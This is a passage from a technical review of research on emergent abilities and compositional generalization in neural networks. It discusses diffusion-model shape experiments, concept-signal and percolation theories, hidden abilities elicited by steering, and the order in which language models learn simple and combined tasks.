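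Knowing the components may not be enough either, because multiplication assumes that skills work as well together as they do apart. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this assumption. It multiplies a language model's accuracies on two single skills to get the accuracy expected if the skills are independent, then checks whether the model does worse on the combination. In its digit tasks, the effect of one trained skill often disappeared when a second trained skill followed it. For most pairs, the first skill's effect was visible less than 20% of the time.

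Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, reaches a compatible result by mathematically analyzing deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network. A network can learn both premises of an inference and still fail to combine them. A single linking fact can then suddenly make many new inferences possible. A forecaster who tracked only whether the network had learned the premises would see no change beforehand.

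### Training time, model size and tasks with one step

The two papers also measure different kinds of growth. The 2022 definition of emergence and the main tests in the mirage paper compare models of different sizes, while the shapes experiment follows one generator through training. Okawa and colleagues extend their hypothesis to size and computing power, but none of the experiments described above tests this by varying the network's size.

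In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish emergent abilities from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and becomes good at test data only much later. They list four differences: researchers study grokking mainly in a single model, over training steps, with a gap between training and test performance, and on toy tasks in small networks. The shapes experiment matches grokking on all four counts, and Okawa and colleagues say that their result is reminiscent of it. They could be right about their generator without explaining much about why a larger language model can do something that a smaller one can't.

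The generator was tested after every epoch of a single run, so widely spaced measurements can't explain the jump, though they might explain one in a family of four language models. But a single run doesn't show how much the timing varies. A skill that appears at epoch 40 in one run might appear at epoch 30 or 60 in another, and averaging over many runs would make the rise look more gradual than it was in any of them.

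Multiplication also doesn't obviously explain some reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that emergence appears not only on tasks with several steps but also on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to prefer the right option. A supporter of the Okawa hypothesis could answer that choosing the right option may take several hidden skills. That is plausible for a question about law or physics, but it is hard to test without knowing what the skills are.

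The threshold in multiple-choice scoring is also an incomplete explanation, because it accounts only for a jump on a single question. A benchmark averages over many questions. If these differ in difficulty, models will cross the threshold on different questions at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually. The average rises sharply only if models cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

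Wei gives another example that is hard to fit into either formula. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply, but a product of rising success rates can't fall. Zhao describes one way a total can behave strangely while its parts are easier to understand, which is when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and three models of increasing size get 10%, 25% and 45% of the hard ones right. If they get 70%, 55% and 80% of the easy ones right, their totals are 40%, 40% and 62.5%. The total stalls and then jumps, although progress on the hard questions was steady. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal this, but someone would still have to explain why the middle model got worse at the easy questions.

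## What later experiments show about sudden gains

Okawa and colleagues could identify colour as what held back the small blue triangles, but they could not explain why the model learned colour last. In 2024, members of the same team took up that question. They also examined whether a model can have an ability before ordinary tests reveal it, and whether performance still jumps when the score is continuous. Other groups have since looked for the same patterns in language models and in images with several objects.

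### Why colour came last

Rarity doesn't seem to be the reason. Small objects and triangles were probably as rare as blue ones in the training images, and colour needed fewer examples than shape.

Park and colleagues tested another explanation on a simpler set of images. They trained generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Across datasets, they varied the contrast between red and blue or the difference between the two sizes. They define a feature's concept signal as how much an image changes when that feature changes. The larger the signal, the fewer training steps the generator needed to get the feature right in 80% of its images of the unseen small blue circles.

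The training loss may explain this. A diffusion model learns by reducing its squared error across the pixels, so a mistake that changes many pixels, or changes them a lot, adds more to the loss than a slightly wrong shade on a small object. When Park and colleagues used three features, the model learned the background colour first, then the object's size, and the object's colour last.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derived the order of learning mathematically. They replaced the image generator with a network that only has to copy its input, a list of numbers with one number per feature. Each training class is a cloud of points along one axis. The cloud's distance from the origin, μ, stands for the strength of the feature's signal, and its spread, σ, for the variety of the examples. The test is a point that combines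 all the features, which never occurs in training. With s training classes, the speed at which the network learns a feature is

a = σ² + μ²/s

The division by s accounts for rarity, because each feature appears in one of s classes. If the spread is small, doubling a feature's signal speeds up learning as much as making the feature four times more common.

In a network with one layer, each feature starts improving at once and then slows down. Two layers change the shape of the curve. Let w be the share of a feature that the network reproduces. If one leaves out the influence of the other features, the equations for two layers reduce to

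dw/dt = 2a × w × (1 − w)

Growth is proportional to w itself, so a feature that starts near zero stays there for a while and then rises steeply. Here are two features that both start at 0.001, with two training classes and very little spread:

| Signal μ | Speed a | Time at which w reaches 10% | Time at which w reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 9.1 |

The weaker feature has barely begun to grow when the stronger one is nearly complete, so an all-or-nothing score for the combination would follow the weaker one. In the two-layer network, even a single skill stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, at a point that depends on the data. This offers a reason for colour itself to improve suddenly, which the multiplicative account lacked.

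Yang and colleagues found that changing the contrast between red and blue could reverse the order in which diffusion models learned colour and size. Concept signal therefore explains the colour bottleneck better than rarity does. It is less useful for explaining the further 20 epochs that the small blue triangles needed, although some of that delay may be because a small triangle covers few pixels.

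The theory also predicts that performance can temporarily get worse during training. Early on, the network forms stray connections between features, which can by chance push the output towards the right combination. As the strongest feature's own connection grows, it suppresses these stray connections, and the output moves towards a class seen in training before turning back. The error on the unseen combination therefore falls, rises and falls again. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a diffusion model. Interference between skills might also explain Wei's examples of language tasks on which performance drops before it jumps.

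### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park and colleagues also trained a generator five times on the circles, saving copies of it along the way. With ordinary prompts, some runs drew small blue circles with nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never learned to. The researchers then tried two other ways to make the saved copies draw these circles. One was to add the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request. The other, which they call overprompting, was to exaggerate the colour in the request, replacing a greyish blue with a stronger one. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps, and neither worked before then.

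In a further test, the researchers took the part of the finished network that processes the request and inserted it into copies saved earlier in training. Copies from about the same point as before could then draw small blue circles. For the last 2,000 steps or so, the generator seems to have been learning mainly to connect the request to a skill it already had.

The delay can be much longer. In one test, a model was trained on photographs of celebrities, none of which showed a woman wearing a hat. After 2 million training steps, ordinary prompts still didn't produce such an image, but changing the model's internal representation did. The accuracy of that second method had already risen at around 500,000 steps.

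Pushing the model towards blue did not work before step 6,000. This is the researchers' best answer to the objection that the push itself supplies part of the ability. They also hypothesize that the hidden ability arrives in a phase transition, an abrupt change like the freezing of water. This hypothesis is less secure, because they measured the hidden ability with classifiers too, and a classifier's boundary can make a gradual change of colour look abrupt.

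Both kinds of score can miss hidden abilities. Suppose that at step 7,000 a request for a small blue circle produces a small red one. The all-or-nothing score is 0, and the partial-credit score is 50%, because the size is right and the colour wrong. Neither score shows that a slightly stronger request would have produced blue. Partial credit measures what a model does with a given prompt, so a developer who relies on it to watch for a dangerous ability could miss one that a cleverer prompt would bring out. Similarly, Park and colleagues note that language models did poorly on several BIG-Bench tasks until researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

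### Do jumps survive a continuous score?

Lubana and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of emergence in 2024. An ability is emergent if performance on a task that needs it improves nonlinearly with scale, if several tasks improve this way at the same time, and if these improvements coincide with the model learning a structure in the data that the ability depends on. The last condition matters most for the mirage debate because it ties the jump to something besides the score. The small blue triangles might not qualify, because no other class shared their final improvement around epoch 40.

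To test the definition, they invented a language whose rules they knew completely. It had a grammar and type constraints, which determine which entities can have which properties, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. There were 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A small transformer learned to write sentences freely, to unscramble shuffled ones, and to write sentences containing given words. It received fresh sentences at every step, so it could not memorize a fixed training set, as networks do in grokking.

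The transformer mastered the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success at following the constraints on verbs rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and its loss suddenly dropped. Soon afterwards, its unscrambling improved sharply, measured both by exact match and by the share of words in the right place. Because the loss is continuous and the share of words gives partial credit, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the sudden gains in this experiment.

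The model took about ten times longer to learn constraints on descriptions, such as which things can be tall. Its accuracy on these rose from about 15%, roughly what it could have reached by memorizing pairs it had seen, to between 30% and 35%. It rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, more a bend in the curve than a jump.

Lubana and colleagues explain this bend with percolation, the theory of how scattered links join up into a connected whole. Draw the entities on one side and the properties on the other, with a line for every pair that the model has seen together. If "man" and "lawyer" share the property of walking, and the model has also seen a stoic man, it can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. With few lines there are only small clusters, and such inferences don't reach far. Once the number of lines passes roughly

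√(number of entities × number of properties)

one large cluster forms, and the model can in principle infer most of the missing pairs. Four times as many properties should therefore double the training needed before the bend. The results for descriptions matched this prediction. For unscrambling, though, the same change made the wait about eight times longer, which the theory does not explain.

The formula predicts how the transition point moves but not when the transition happens. One class in this language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its threshold is about 400 lines, or 0.25% of the possible pairs, while the language contained 15% of them. Presumably the model had to train on each pair many times before it could use the pair.

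*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 review, describes a jump in how well language models use earlier text. Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured this as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, a continuous measure of how much the extra context helps. It changed abruptly during a short stretch of training, while the total loss showed only a small bump. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, formed in the same stretch. They depend on another part of the network that keeps track of the previous token. When the researchers built that part's contribution into the network, the jump came earlier in deeper models and appeared in one-layer models that otherwise never had it. The lack of one component had therefore delayed the combined ability.

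The review also cites *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), which looked for jumps inside a smooth loss curve. The researchers trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. After about 1,000 steps, the average loss was nearly flat. They then split the loss by output digit and by the direction in which training was moving the network's weights. Grouping digits whose curves changed together picked out those that needed a carried one, so carrying shows up as a skill with its own timing. In the purest group, 97% of the digits needed a carry, compared with 51% when the researchers used each digit's ordinary loss.

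In these results, sudden changes at different times add up to a smooth average, which is the reverse of the mirage argument, where the score makes smooth progress look sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues count hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of their groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But they define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and nearly every curve has such a point. The count therefore shows that many skills improved after the average had flattened, but it doesn't measure how sharply they improved. A similar analysis of a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia found groups for particular grammatical constructions. Larger models would require a version of the method that needs less computation.

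Some studies find that the components change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports controlled experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually and only their combined effect was sharp. In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025), the diffusion models learned rules of composition level by level. With little data or training, they produced text and images that were coherent only over short distances, and this distance grew steadily as data or training increased. A test that accepted only fully coherent pages would still show a late jump.

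### Do component skills come first in language models?

If a task needs all its components, a model should never master the task before mastering them all. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 copies of each model, saved during the first trillion tokens of training.

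Even models from different developers passed a fixed accuracy threshold on tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is encouraging for forecasting, though the agreement dropped substantially when the researchers set the threshold relative to each model's own best score.

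In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task passed the threshold no earlier than its components. In 19 it passed before one of them, and in 3 before both. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with a strict logical AND. Some may be noise, or a test of a simple skill may be harder than it looks. A model might also have seen "RUNNING" often enough to produce it without going through the two steps.

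Even the 54 favourable cases don't support Okawa over Schaeffer, because Liu and colleagues scored every task by exact match. If two independent skills are each right 80% of the time, their combination is right only 64% of the time, and it doesn't reach an 80% threshold until both skills reach about 89%. The combination therefore reaches the threshold later than either skill, whether the skills improve suddenly or smoothly.

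They got a more telling result when they tried to predict the learning curve of a combined task without testing the model on it. They compared the model's internal representation of that task with its representations of other tasks, then combined the known curves of the most similar ones. When they used both simple and combined tasks, their predictions for one model with 7 billion parameters were off by 7 percentage points on average. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose to 21 points and the predictions for every other model also got worse, so combined tasks evidently share something that their components lack.

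The method fills in a task's missing curve using other tasks' scores from the same point in training, so it does not yet forecast later performance. The analysis also excluded tasks whose scores hardly moved, though these are the cases a forecaster would most want to understand. Most were combinations that involved reversing a word, and their scores stayed near zero.

### When the parts are not enough

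In harder image tasks, a generator can learn every component and still fail to combine them in new ways. In Jeong and colleagues' crowded scenes, accuracy fell on unseen combinations, but the generator stayed accurate with colours and positions on combinations it had seen.

The generator's mistakes differed by task. When it got a colour wrong, it usually chose a similar one, such as red or blue for purple. When it got a number wrong, it was usually off by one. A score that gave partial credit for near misses would show progress on both tasks. Mistakes about position had no clear pattern, so such a score would reveal little there.

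Jeong and colleagues then tried more realistic scenes, with pairs of objects from ten categories. When asked for a pair that had never appeared together in training, the generator often drew only one object. Large commercial-style models have a related weakness, typically scoring above 80% on tasks with one object but often below 50% on tasks with several. If a model had an independent 80% chance of drawing each object correctly, it would get two objects right 64% of the time. The tasks aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that combining objects is difficult in itself.

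Rydel distinguishes two reasons for such failures. The training data may determine the right answer while the network is still learning it slowly, or the data may not determine the answer, in which case more training on the same data won't either. In Rydel's artificial worlds, entities have positions and relations are steps between them. One z step should equal an x step followed by a y step. A network can learn examples of all three steps and still have no evidence for this rule if no z example connects the start and end of a known x-then-y path.

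Adding one such fact made the rule learnable. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with two or three layers got every unseen combination right, while identical networks without the new fact got about 3% right. When a single fact connected two structures that a network had learned separately, the network could make nearly all of 80 new inferences. As in the percolation model, the sudden gain comes from new connections rather than from multiplying success rates.

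Where the data determined the rules, Rydel could predict when a network would learn each one, usually to within one test interval. Both sides of the emergence debate would like to have such forecasts, but these required the complete list of training facts and the network's starting weights, and the networks were linear.

The coloured shapes show that image generators are far from that setting. If features added together, as steps do in Rydel's worlds, a generator could have learned "small" even from Okawa and colleagues' badly chosen training set. It could have learned what "triangle" and "blue" contribute from the three classes of large objects, and attributed whatever remained in the small blue triangles to "small". Instead, the generator confused "small" with "small triangle".
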